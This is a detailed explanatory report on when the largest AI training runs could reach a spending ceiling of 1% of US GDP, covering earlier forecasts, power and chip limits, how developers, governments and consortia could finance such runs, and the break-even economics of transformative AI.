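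Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including experiments before the final run, and took $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as the most that the American government would pay. At that pace, costs would reach the limit in five to six years, in 2023 or 2024. A company that could spend $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, would hit its limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialized chips that made computation another 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years, which gives Carey's full range of 3.5 to 10 years. (The calculation enters a time where it needs a rate, but correcting this moves the five-to-six-year estimate forward by only four to six months.)

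Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the trend OpenAI reported, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have cost $450 million at Google's cloud prices. If the trend continued and prices stayed constant, the cost would pass 1% of US GDP in mid-2024 and all of US GDP in June 2026. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027, less than a year later.

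Both analyses were right that the trend had to end, but it ended long before money ran out. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computation the trend implied for its release date, and Lohn and Musser acknowledged that the slowdown might already have begun. In 2024, when the trend implied a run costing 1% of GDP, the largest run cost less than 0.2% of that amount.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to last another five years. Continuing the trend from AlphaGo Zero's size would have led to a training run in mid-2023 about 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

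Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on algorithms and specialized applications than on ever larger runs. But runs kept growing very fast, though no longer elevenfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the trend OpenAI identified had continued, training runs would have reached the size of Grok 4's in about September 2022, almost three years before xAI released the model.

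### Cottier's forecast of 2040

Ben Cottier's 2023 analysis for Epoch AI extrapolated costs instead of computation. It used a fixed threshold of $233 billion and produced four dates:

| Basis | Starting cost | Growth a year | Reaches $233 billion | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all notable systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 3.1-fold | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| Trend for the largest systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 1.6-fold | 2047 | 2035–2071 |
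| Cottier's independent impression | $200 million in 2025 | 2-fold | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
| Cottier's best guess | $380 million in 2025 | 1.6-fold | 2040 | 2033–2062 |

The starting cost in the best guess was close to Grok 4's, but the growth rate was too low, at least so far. Early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero had flattened the trend for the largest systems. Cottier noted that spending on the largest systems could not keep growing so much more slowly than spending on all systems, because ordinary models would soon overtake the largest ones.

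With the later estimate of 2.4-fold growth, spending that starts from Cottier's $380 million reaches the threshold in 2032 instead of 2040. Cotra's curve, with a sharp cap, reaches its ceiling in 2042.

### The same calculation with present costs

The next table shows when a run would cost 1% of American GDP, for three starting costs and three growth rates. The 3.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training costs were growing as of November 2026. The $6 billion starting cost is the middle estimate given earlier for the largest run of 2026, at rental prices, though no developer has reported such a run.

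| Starting cost | 1.4-fold a year (Cotra) | 2.4-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, $40 million in March 2023 | 2051 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Grok 4, $490 million in July 2025 | 2045 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Estimated largest run of 2026, $6 billion | 2039 | 2031 | 2029 |

At 2.4-fold growth, projections from the costs of GPT-4 and Grok 4 reach the ceiling at nearly the same date because Grok 4's cost was only a little above the trend. A twelvefold higher starting cost, in the last row, brings the date forward by only about two years. If costs grow from Grok 4's at rates within the confidence interval for the 2.4-fold estimate, spending reaches the ceiling between 2031 and 2035.

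Growth in costs should slow around 2027, when training runs reach their nine-month limit. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so once runs stop getting longer, cost growth would fall from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year. If costs start at Grok 4's level and grow 3.5-fold a year until mid-2027 and 2.5-fold a year after that, they reach the ceiling around the start of 2032.

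Capital outlay would reach 1% of GDP sooner. If hardware spending grew 2.5-fold a year from the $800 million for GPT-4, it would reach that level in late 2029. The largest data center that Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of $35 billion. According to Epoch AI, the cost of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every 13 months. At that rate, the cost of a site like New Carlisle would also reach 1% of GDP in late 2029. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* gives a hardware cost of $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in June 2025. The same growth from that figure would reach 1% of GDP in 2031.

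Some alarming projections use outlay without making this obvious. Fortune (2024) reports Lennart Heim's warning that the hardware for one model could theoretically cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s. Increasing outlay 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4's level does give that result in early 2035, but the cost of renting the hardware for the run would be far smaller.

All these dates assume that developers can turn money into working chips as fast as they can raise it.

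### Power, chips and construction time

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the size of the largest training run that physical constraints would allow by 2030, assuming a run of two to nine months.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of AI chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
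| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as data moves through the model and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first and chips second.

Grok 4's training run got about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. If that improves by 49% a year, Epoch AI's figure for chips since 2023, a dollar will buy about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in mid-2030. The feasible run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then cost about $27 billion, less than a tenth of Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP. A run at the ceiling would take about 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than even the high estimate of available power would allow. On these numbers, a run can't reach the ceiling by 2030, however much a company wants to spend.

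Newer evidence points the same way. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list of planned sites implies slower growth, with the record doubling about every ten months, from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. Companies may announce larger sites, but they have little time left to build one by January 2028.

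The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors in one unit. To keep runs growing fivefold a year, developers have to train for longer or take a larger share of the world's chips.

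The leading AI labs still have some room to grow faster than the world's supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the world's AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

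Construction time slows spending even when investors are willing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A developer can rent $30 million of chips almost at once, and buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A data center costing several billion dollars takes one to two years. An investment of around $300 billion, close to 1% of GDP, requires new chip factories, which take four to five years.

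Investors also want to see how one generation of models performs before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean fewer chances to raise spending. Epoch AI calculates that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, when current growth would produce it, to about 2035. The delay applies to a developer's whole stock of chips, and a single run can grow faster than that stock for a year or two if the developer shifts chips away from other work. Construction can also go much faster than usual, as when xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

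A government could relax some of these limits by pooling companies' chips and giving a project priority for electricity. Berg and Ho estimate that an American project spending 0.8% of GDP a year for three years could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. It would use 7.4 gigawatts of power and chips equivalent to 27 million H100s. The power estimate looks low because it assumes chips draw only 40% of their rated power. If they drew 75%, as Cottier and colleagues assume for training, they would need about 14 gigawatts.

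Together these constraints make 2030 too early for a training run at the spending ceiling and make even 2033 doubtful. Spending could reach the ceiling in the early 2030s only if chip factories and power plants expanded much faster than they have since 2024, or if one buyer controlled most of their output.

### How fast computation grows after saturation

The yearly growth factors for spending and for FLOP per dollar multiply to give the growth in computation, which falls sharply once spending can grow only with GDP:

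| | Spending on the run | FLOP per dollar | Computation in the run | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 3.5-fold | 1.49-fold | 5.2-fold | 1.4 years |
| At the ceiling, with recent chip progress | 1.03-fold | 1.49-fold | 1.5-fold | 5.4 years |
| Cotra's model before saturation, from 2025 | 1.41-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.7 years |
| Cotra's model after saturation | 1.03-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.4-fold | 7.5 years |

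The slowdown from present growth would be much sharper than the one in Cotra's model, where spending growth has already fallen by 2025. A smaller slowdown in computation may come first, because the length of training runs is limited. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the speed of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from GPT-4's system to the one OpenAI planned for 2026. Multiplying this by the 1.4-fold annual growth in training time gives the observed fivefold growth in computation. If runs stop getting longer around 2027, growth in computation would fall to about 3.55-fold a year while spending is still far below the ceiling.

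*Transformative AI and Compute* lists the hardware gains that Cotra thought could make computation about 144 times cheaper over 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of about 3, and designs specialized for deep learning would contribute a factor of about 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from lower prices, as manufacturers spread development costs over longer production runs and make chips at larger scale. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would level off by 2100 after a millionfold improvement, so growth in computation would eventually fall toward the 3% growth rate of GDP.

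### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in computation would do to AI's abilities. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has three parts:

1. The time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by a factor for better algorithms.
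2. Algorithms improve through computation spent on experiments, and further improvements may get harder to find.
3. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and the computation used for research and training grew at constant exponential rates.

From these assumptions they derive that the two growth rates are proportional:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future computation growth ÷ past computation growth)

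The growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving a rate doubles the doubling time. When computation grows more slowly, developers train smaller models than they otherwise would and run fewer of the experiments that improve algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computation keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after growth slows.

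Saturation at Cotra's ceiling would be a more severe slowdown than the one OpenAI projects. If growth in all of a developer's research computing slowed from 5.2-fold to 1.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would fall to about a quarter of its previous value. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, would then double about every 27 months. But the ceiling limits spending on a single run, so a developer could keep increasing its spending on experiments after reaching it.

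The evidence for proportionality is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training computation at a similar rate in both. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. Returns seemed to weaken slightly for the largest models. Allowing for this lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, so the results depend heavily on whether returns do weaken, which data from two families can't establish.

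Adding human researchers to the model matters less, since halving the growth in computation then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, also predicts that limits on computation will slow progress, but that more investment in algorithms would offset part of the loss.

Two assumptions could make the estimated delays too long. The model rules out AI systems that speed up algorithmic research without more computation. It also assumes that the time horizon grows steadily, but METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in the data Whitfill and colleagues used. Their milestone dates are therefore outdated. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows no comparable acceleration in the supply of computing, so the link between computation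 and ability is probably looser than strict proportionality implies.

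## Who could pay: a company, a government or a consortium

Cotra's ceiling for spending on a training run is 1% of American GDP, which was about $320 billion in 2026. Even if power plants and chip factories could support a run that large, someone would have to pay for it. Cotra based her figure for 2040 on the finances of a single technology company and her ceiling on national projects, so the likely buyer changes from a company to a government as projected spending rises.

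### What a company can raise

In 2020 Cotra assumed that a company could spend its cash and borrow another 10% to 50% of its market value. By that measure Anthropic, which is only five years old, could already spend between $370 billion and $930 billion, compared with the $150 billion to $600 billion that Cotra's assumptions gave for a whole project in 2040, before adjusting for inflation. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In November 2026 it raised about $79 billion by selling shares on the stock market and another $26 billion from seven partners, including Google and Nvidia (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That makes about $227 billion, and borrowing 10% to 50% of its December market value of $1.4 trillion would add $140 billion to $700 billion.

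But Anthropic has already committed most of this money. It has promised about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

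Some of these contracts work much like debt. Tully counts $630 billion in infrastructure agreements and finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value, so it owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. That is 31% of its market value, well inside the range Cotra thought a company could borrow.

The top of Cotra's range looks unaffordable for now. The US government pays close to 5% interest on ten-year loans (Croucher 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*), and companies generally pay more. Even at 5%, interest on a $700 billion debt would cost Anthropic $35 billion a year, about half its current revenue.

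OpenAI has similar plans and weaker finances. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% higher than the company had forecast. OpenAI also expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

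| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9–13.5 billion |
| New capital raised in 2026 | at least $170 billion | at least $121 billion |
| Future computing and infrastructure | $895 billion committed, including some other spending | $856 billion planned for 2026 to 2030 |

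*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the lower figure for OpenAI's loss. Dina gives the higher one, which includes share-based pay. OpenAI's valuation is the price it is asking investors to pay, whereas Anthropic's is a market price.

In 2026, Anthropic raised capital equal to 12% of its valuation, and OpenAI raised capital equal to 10% of its own. The low end of Cotra's assumption therefore holds up well, although both companies raised the money mostly by selling shares instead of borrowing. Shareholders can't demand repayment if a model disappoints, so selling shares suits a risky training run better than borrowing. But selling shares also dilutes the existing owners, who may object to doing it every year.

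The established technology companies have less spare cash than in 2020, when Cotra pointed to reserves of $50 billion to $100 billion. Croucher cites a November 2026 review by the European Central Bank, which found that free cash flow (the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure) had turned negative that year at most of the American hyperscalers. They increasingly borrow to make up the difference, and some of the debt doesn't appear on their balance sheets. The review also cites forecasts that the largest American technology companies could spend a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030. These companies have shown they will spend far more on AI than they did in 2020, but a further large increase depends on lenders or on profits from AI.

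### What the companies' plans could buy

OpenAI's plan gives a rough idea of what a company could spend on one run. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected spending $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In the budgets examined earlier, research took about 60% of computing, and final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of research computing. If OpenAI's plan follows those proportions, all its final runs together will cost $49 billion to $116 billion over the five years, or an average of $10 billion to $23 billion a year.

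A company with that budget could comfortably pay for the runs on Cotra's curve, which reaches only $5.7 billion (in 2020 dollars) in 2030. But OpenAI couldn't pay for a run at the ceiling out of one year's budget, even if it stopped serving customers and running experiments. Its entire computing and infrastructure budget averages $171 billion a year, about half of 1% of GDP.

The plan also depends on money OpenAI doesn't yet have. It assumes that revenue will reach $350 billion in 2030, about ten times the 2026 figure, and that OpenAI will spend $278 billion more than its business brings in over the five years. OpenAI now expects 31% of that shortfall to come in 2026 and 2027. Stan notes that partners finance much of the construction, which is how planned spending could rise while the projected shortfall fell from about $305 billion in May.

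### The argument that investors would run out of money

In 2025, sceptics of the *AI 2027* scenario argued that investors couldn't supply sums like these. They took the roughly $4 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 and projected growth of 2.6 times a year, reaching $183 billion in 2028. Venture capital funds had invested only $155 billion in enterprise software worldwide in 2024. The sceptics said most other investors want profits as well as growth, so OpenAI would have to become profitable or stop growing. They doubted it could ever again raise as much as the $30 billion to $40 billion it was then raising.

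If they were right, a small difference in how much computation advanced AI needs could greatly change when it arrives. AI that could be built at 2027 spending levels might arrive on schedule, but if it needed one more year of spending growth, it might be delayed until the mid-2030s because funding would collapse before anyone could build it.

Others replied that a developer could cut research spending if progress slowed, since its competitors would also be short of money and wouldn't pull ahead. They also expected AI close to such abilities to earn enough to keep investors interested.

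The prediction about fundraising was wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Venture capital was a poor guide to how much money was available, because companies that sell computing had their own reasons to invest and the stock market could supply far more than venture funds. The sceptics also thought it implausible that the leading developer would earn $140 billion in 2027, as the scenario projected. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was already equivalent to $68 billion a year.

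They have a better case on profits. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured only about $11 billion by early December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Anthropic, which was close to breaking even, raised $105 billion during the same period. Investors are still willing to put large sums into AI developers, but they now seem to care a good deal about losses.

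Revenue may not keep growing fast enough to settle who could pay. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) infers from the quarterly totals that monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. Blodget also points to companies such as CoreWeave, which borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centers to rent out and now face higher interest rates and doubts about demand.

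Share prices limit funding too. In November the Nasdaq stock index fell 10% in one week, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Croucher. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that shares in the makers of data center equipment dropped earlier that month, two days after American voters rejected data centers. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion instead of the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion investors expected a few weeks before. If a company can raise a fixed percentage of its market value, a drop from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion cuts its funding by a quarter. Cotra's smooth curve leaves out such swings, which could delay an individual run by a year or more without changing the long-term trend.

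### A national project

A government can spend without expecting a profit. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

Berg and Ho calculated that such a project would have about $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and $244 billion at NASA's peak share during the Apollo program. They used two methods to estimate the largest training run this money could buy.

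The first starts from the higher budget:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware.
2. The computing speed that a dollar buys starts at the level of Nvidia's H100 chip and improves by 30% a year.
3. The final run uses all the hardware for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit.
4. The run performs about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several thousand times as much as GPT-4's.

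The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes that the government pools nearly all the AI chips in the United States, the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho estimate that this would allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Under the first method's assumptions about speed, however, 27 million H100s would perform only about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which is closer to Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

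These budgets pay for hardware that the project would still own after the run, so they aren't directly comparable to Cotra's ceiling, even though the amounts look similar. The next table converts them into her terms, assuming as before that 100 days' rent costs 12% of the purchase price, and that GDP is $34 trillion in 2027.

| | Manhattan Project's peak share | NASA's peak share |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $122 billion | $244 billion |
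| Hardware bought over three years | $293 billion | $586 billion |
| Computation in a 100-day run | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Rent for 100 days | $35 billion, 0.1% of GDP | $70 billion, 0.2% of GDP |
| Rent for nine months | $95 billion, 0.3% of GDP | $190 billion, 0.6% of GDP |

A project funded at NASA's peak share of GDP would not spend 1% of GDP on a training run, even if it used every chip for nine months. To spend 1% in 100 days, it would need nearly five times that funding. A government might spend at that rate in a war, but neither of the precedents behind Cotra's ceiling reached it.

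Private companies have also caught up with these budgets. Amazon alone expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026. A government's main contribution could be control over how companies use what they buy. Berg and Ho estimate that merging American computing under one organization, even with no new money, would give the largest project four to five times more computing power than it would otherwise have and bring larger runs forward by about a year.

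A government could also speed up construction. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require suppliers to fill its orders first, as it did more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Berg and Ho think the project could get its electricity from gas-fired plants already planned for 2027. They put the typical cost of building this much capacity at about $8 billion, which is a small part of the budget, so the project could pay a large premium for speed.

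Their estimate assumes ample political support. They note that a national project might come about in a war, for example over Taiwan, which could cut off its supply of chips. A sudden rise in demand could also push up chip prices. Each jump in scale requires trial runs, which take time whatever the budget.

A national program might not put most of its money into one run either. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose a program closer to Apollo and reject the Manhattan Project as a model. Their program would pay for energy, public data, safety research, education and help for small businesses adopting AI. Such a program could cost as much as Apollo and still train a smaller model than a private developer does.

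On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined answer to Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was November 2027 as of about October 2025. Respondents to a related question gave only an 11% chance that the first group to develop AGI will be part of a government project.

### State money in China and the Gulf

China is the other country with an economy large enough for such a project. At market exchange rates its GDP is less than two thirds of America's, so 1% of it is somewhat under $200 billion. Chessen and Martell consider China especially good at building on this scale. They cite its plans to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and say it adds five times as much to its power supply each year as the United States does.

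American export controls limit the chips China can buy, though Chessen and Martell expect China to compensate partly by using many older chips. In Cotra's model, this would raise spending on a run and lower the FLOP per dollar. A Chinese project could therefore spend the most on a training run without using the most compute.

The Chinese state has funded the wider industry as well as models. Its third national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to support chipmakers over many years. That total is less than half of what a project would spend in one year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

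Gulf states have invested mainly as partners in other countries' projects. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. Foreign investment slightly weakens the case for tying the spending ceiling to one country's GDP, since an American developer can also draw on Gulf and Japanese savings.

### Whether a state could buy chips at cost

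A state might also pay less for each chip. Nvidia has charged about $33,000 for an H100, and one comparison with a gaming chip of similar size suggests that Nvidia could break even at $1,500. If a government could insist on that price, or have its own industry make an equivalent chip, it would pay 22 times less. With the price of computation halving every two years, that saving would equal about nine years of falling prices.

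This overstates the saving considerably. Cottier and colleagues estimate that chips make up only 44% of a run's amortized cost. If chips cost 22 times less and nothing else changed, the whole run would cost 1.7 times less. The $1,500 is probably also too low, because an AI chip needs expensive memory and packaging that a gaming chip doesn't. The earlier estimate put the cost of making Google's TPU v4 at about a fifth or a sixth of a comparable chip's selling price. At that ratio, the run would cost 1.6 times less.

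In Cotra's model, falling prices would produce a saving of that size in under two years. The saving would also count as an increase in FLOP per dollar rather than in spending, and companies that design their own chips, such as Google, already get much of it. A lower price wouldn't increase the supply of chips either, so if factories were already running at capacity, a government that paid only the cost of production would have to take chips from other buyers.

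### Joint ventures and money from suppliers

A group of companies can finance hardware that none of them would buy alone. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion. They made the announcement at the White House, but the US government was not among the funders.

In these ventures, the partners typically pay part of the cost, and lenders lend the rest because a developer has promised to rent the computing capacity for years. The developer can then start training without paying for the whole site. Meta is also taking this approach in Louisiana and Texas.

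Lenders have so far been willing to finance the companies that lease data centers to OpenAI. Oracle said in November 2026 that it had raised all the money it needed for its current construction for OpenAI, including some from suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Such financing helps with one of the main difficulties in Cotra's forecast for 2040, which is that a 100-day run would need roughly $830 billion of hardware. Several owners could share that cost and rent the hardware to others afterward.

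Suppliers finance developers more directly by buying their shares. Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February, alongside new agreements to supply it with computing. If Nvidia invests $30 billion and OpenAI spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia has in effect exchanged those chips for shares in OpenAI. The chips cost Nvidia less than $30 billion to make, so it can accept more risk than an investor who sells nothing to OpenAI.

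This lets developers spend more than they could otherwise raise, but it also makes the companies more dependent on each other. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia loses both the value of its OpenAI shares and a major customer. Anthropic, by contrast, is moving toward buying more equipment itself. Tully reports that the company will buy the chips for some data centers that others operate, after spending only $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026. Chips and related equipment account for around 80% of such a data center's cost, so the change shifts most of the financing from Anthropic's partners to Anthropic.

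Pooled money usually funds many training runs rather than a single one. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which train competing models, and Stargate's data centers serve OpenAI's customers as well as its researchers. For a consortium to raise S in Cotra's model, its members would have to train a model together. Each would then give up the chance of having a better model than the others, which is a large part of why companies pay for training runs.

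Even with cooperation, spending would remain far below the ceiling. If pooling made the largest run four to five times as expensive, as Berg and Ho's estimate implies, the middle estimate for 2026 would rise from $6 billion to $24–30 billion, or slightly less than 0.1% of GDP.

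## Whether the expected payoff would justify spending more than one percent of GDP

A company that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars still needs a reason to spend them on one training run. Cotra based her ceiling of 1% of GDP on two government megaprojects, without estimating what a transformative model would earn. In 2020, replying to a comment on her draft, she sketched a method that would start from the earnings, but she didn't carry it out:

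1. Estimate the surplus that a transformative model would create worldwide, which she thought would follow easily from the definition.
2. Estimate how much of that surplus the firm that trained the model would capture as profit.
3. Project the size of the leading firm, either from the size of the world economy or from the profits on smaller models.
4. Work out what a rational firm would invest.

The commenter answered that the funding might well be "irrational". One of Microsoft's owners, for example, spent much of the fortune he made from the company on global development, which does little for Microsoft's profits. Someone might likewise fund transformative AI from a philanthropy or exploration budget and spend more than the expected profit would justify.

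Cotra agreed that spending could differ from the rational amount, but thought it more likely to be too low than too high. Transformative AI could be more profitable than any earlier investment, and companies might not be able to raise enough capital to take full advantage of it.

### The break-even calculation

A firm that cares only about expected profit should spend no more on a project than

p × G × c / r

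- p is the probability that the project succeeds.
- G is the yearly gain to the world economy if it does.
- c is the share of the gain that the firm captures as profit.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require.

Dividing a constant yearly profit by the discount rate r gives its present value. At a rate of 10%, for instance, $1 a year forever is worth $10 today.

Suppose a transformative model would raise world product, about $115 trillion a year, by 10%:

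1. The gain is $11.5 trillion a year.
2. If the firm captures 5%, it earns $575 billion a year.
3. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth $5.75 trillion.
4. If the project has a 10% chance of success, the firm can spend up to $575 billion.

A training run with a 1% chance of success breaks even at a cost of about $57 billion. A run at Cotra's spending ceiling of about $320 billion needs at least a 5.6% chance of success to break even.

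But the firm has to pay for the whole project. If that costs two to ten times as much as the run, as Cotra guessed, the chance of success has to be at least 11% at the low end of that range and 56% at the high end.

The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are rough judgments.

| Input | Range | Justified spending |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1% to 50% | $57 billion to $2.9 trillion |
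| Gain, as a share of world product | 10% to 100% | $575 billion to $5.8 trillion |
| Share captured | 2% to 20% | $230 billion to $2.3 trillion |
| Discount rate | 20% to 5% | $290 billion to $1.2 trillion |

The chance of success matters most because it is the least certain factor in the expected payoff. It depends mainly on how much computation a transformative model needs, which is the most uncertain quantity in Cotra's framework.

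A 10% gain is modest for a model that meets her definition. If the world economy grew by 30% a year instead of 3%, it would be 10% larger than otherwise within about five months. The simple formula then stops working, because profits that keep growing faster than the discount rate have an infinite present value. In practice growth would eventually slow, or investors would demand a higher return.

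Economists disagree about how much AI would raise that return. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that the prospect of AI booms adds about half a percentage point to the risk-free interest rate and three points to the extra return on shares over that rate. Adding both to the 10% discount rate raises it to 13.5%, which lowers the $575 billion to about $430 billion. But in a February 2026 poll reported in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

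Justified spending similarly falls to about $360 billion if profits start five years after the firm pays for the project.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI has built a much more detailed model of how much AI investment would be worthwhile. Its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) calculates the best investment path for the whole world instead of for one firm. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), imagines a "social planner" who controls the world's resources and wants to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The model links investment to output in a loop:

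1. **Investment.** The planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on better chips and algorithms.
2. **Computation.** New hardware adds to the world's stock of computing, which loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence. Better chips improve only new purchases, while better algorithms make the entire stock more useful. The stock multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms is called effective compute.
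3. **Training and use.** The planner spends some effective compute on training the largest model and the rest on running it. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. In one example, 100 times as much computation in use has the same effect on ability as ten times as much in training.
4. **Automation.** More training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do. The computation left for running models determines how many "digital workers" can do those tasks.
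5. **Output.** Human and digital workers, together with capital and natural resources, produce output, and the planner can reinvest part of it.

The automation step uses a training requirement, as Cotra's framework does. Let T be the effective compute needed to automate every task, and let d be the number of orders of magnitude below T at which automation starts to rise. If AI can already do a share a of tasks, then between those two points

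share automated = a + (1 − a) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + d) / d

where C is the effective compute behind the largest model, including the allowance for longer use. If a is 10% and d is 5, each tenfold increase in C automates another 18% of tasks.

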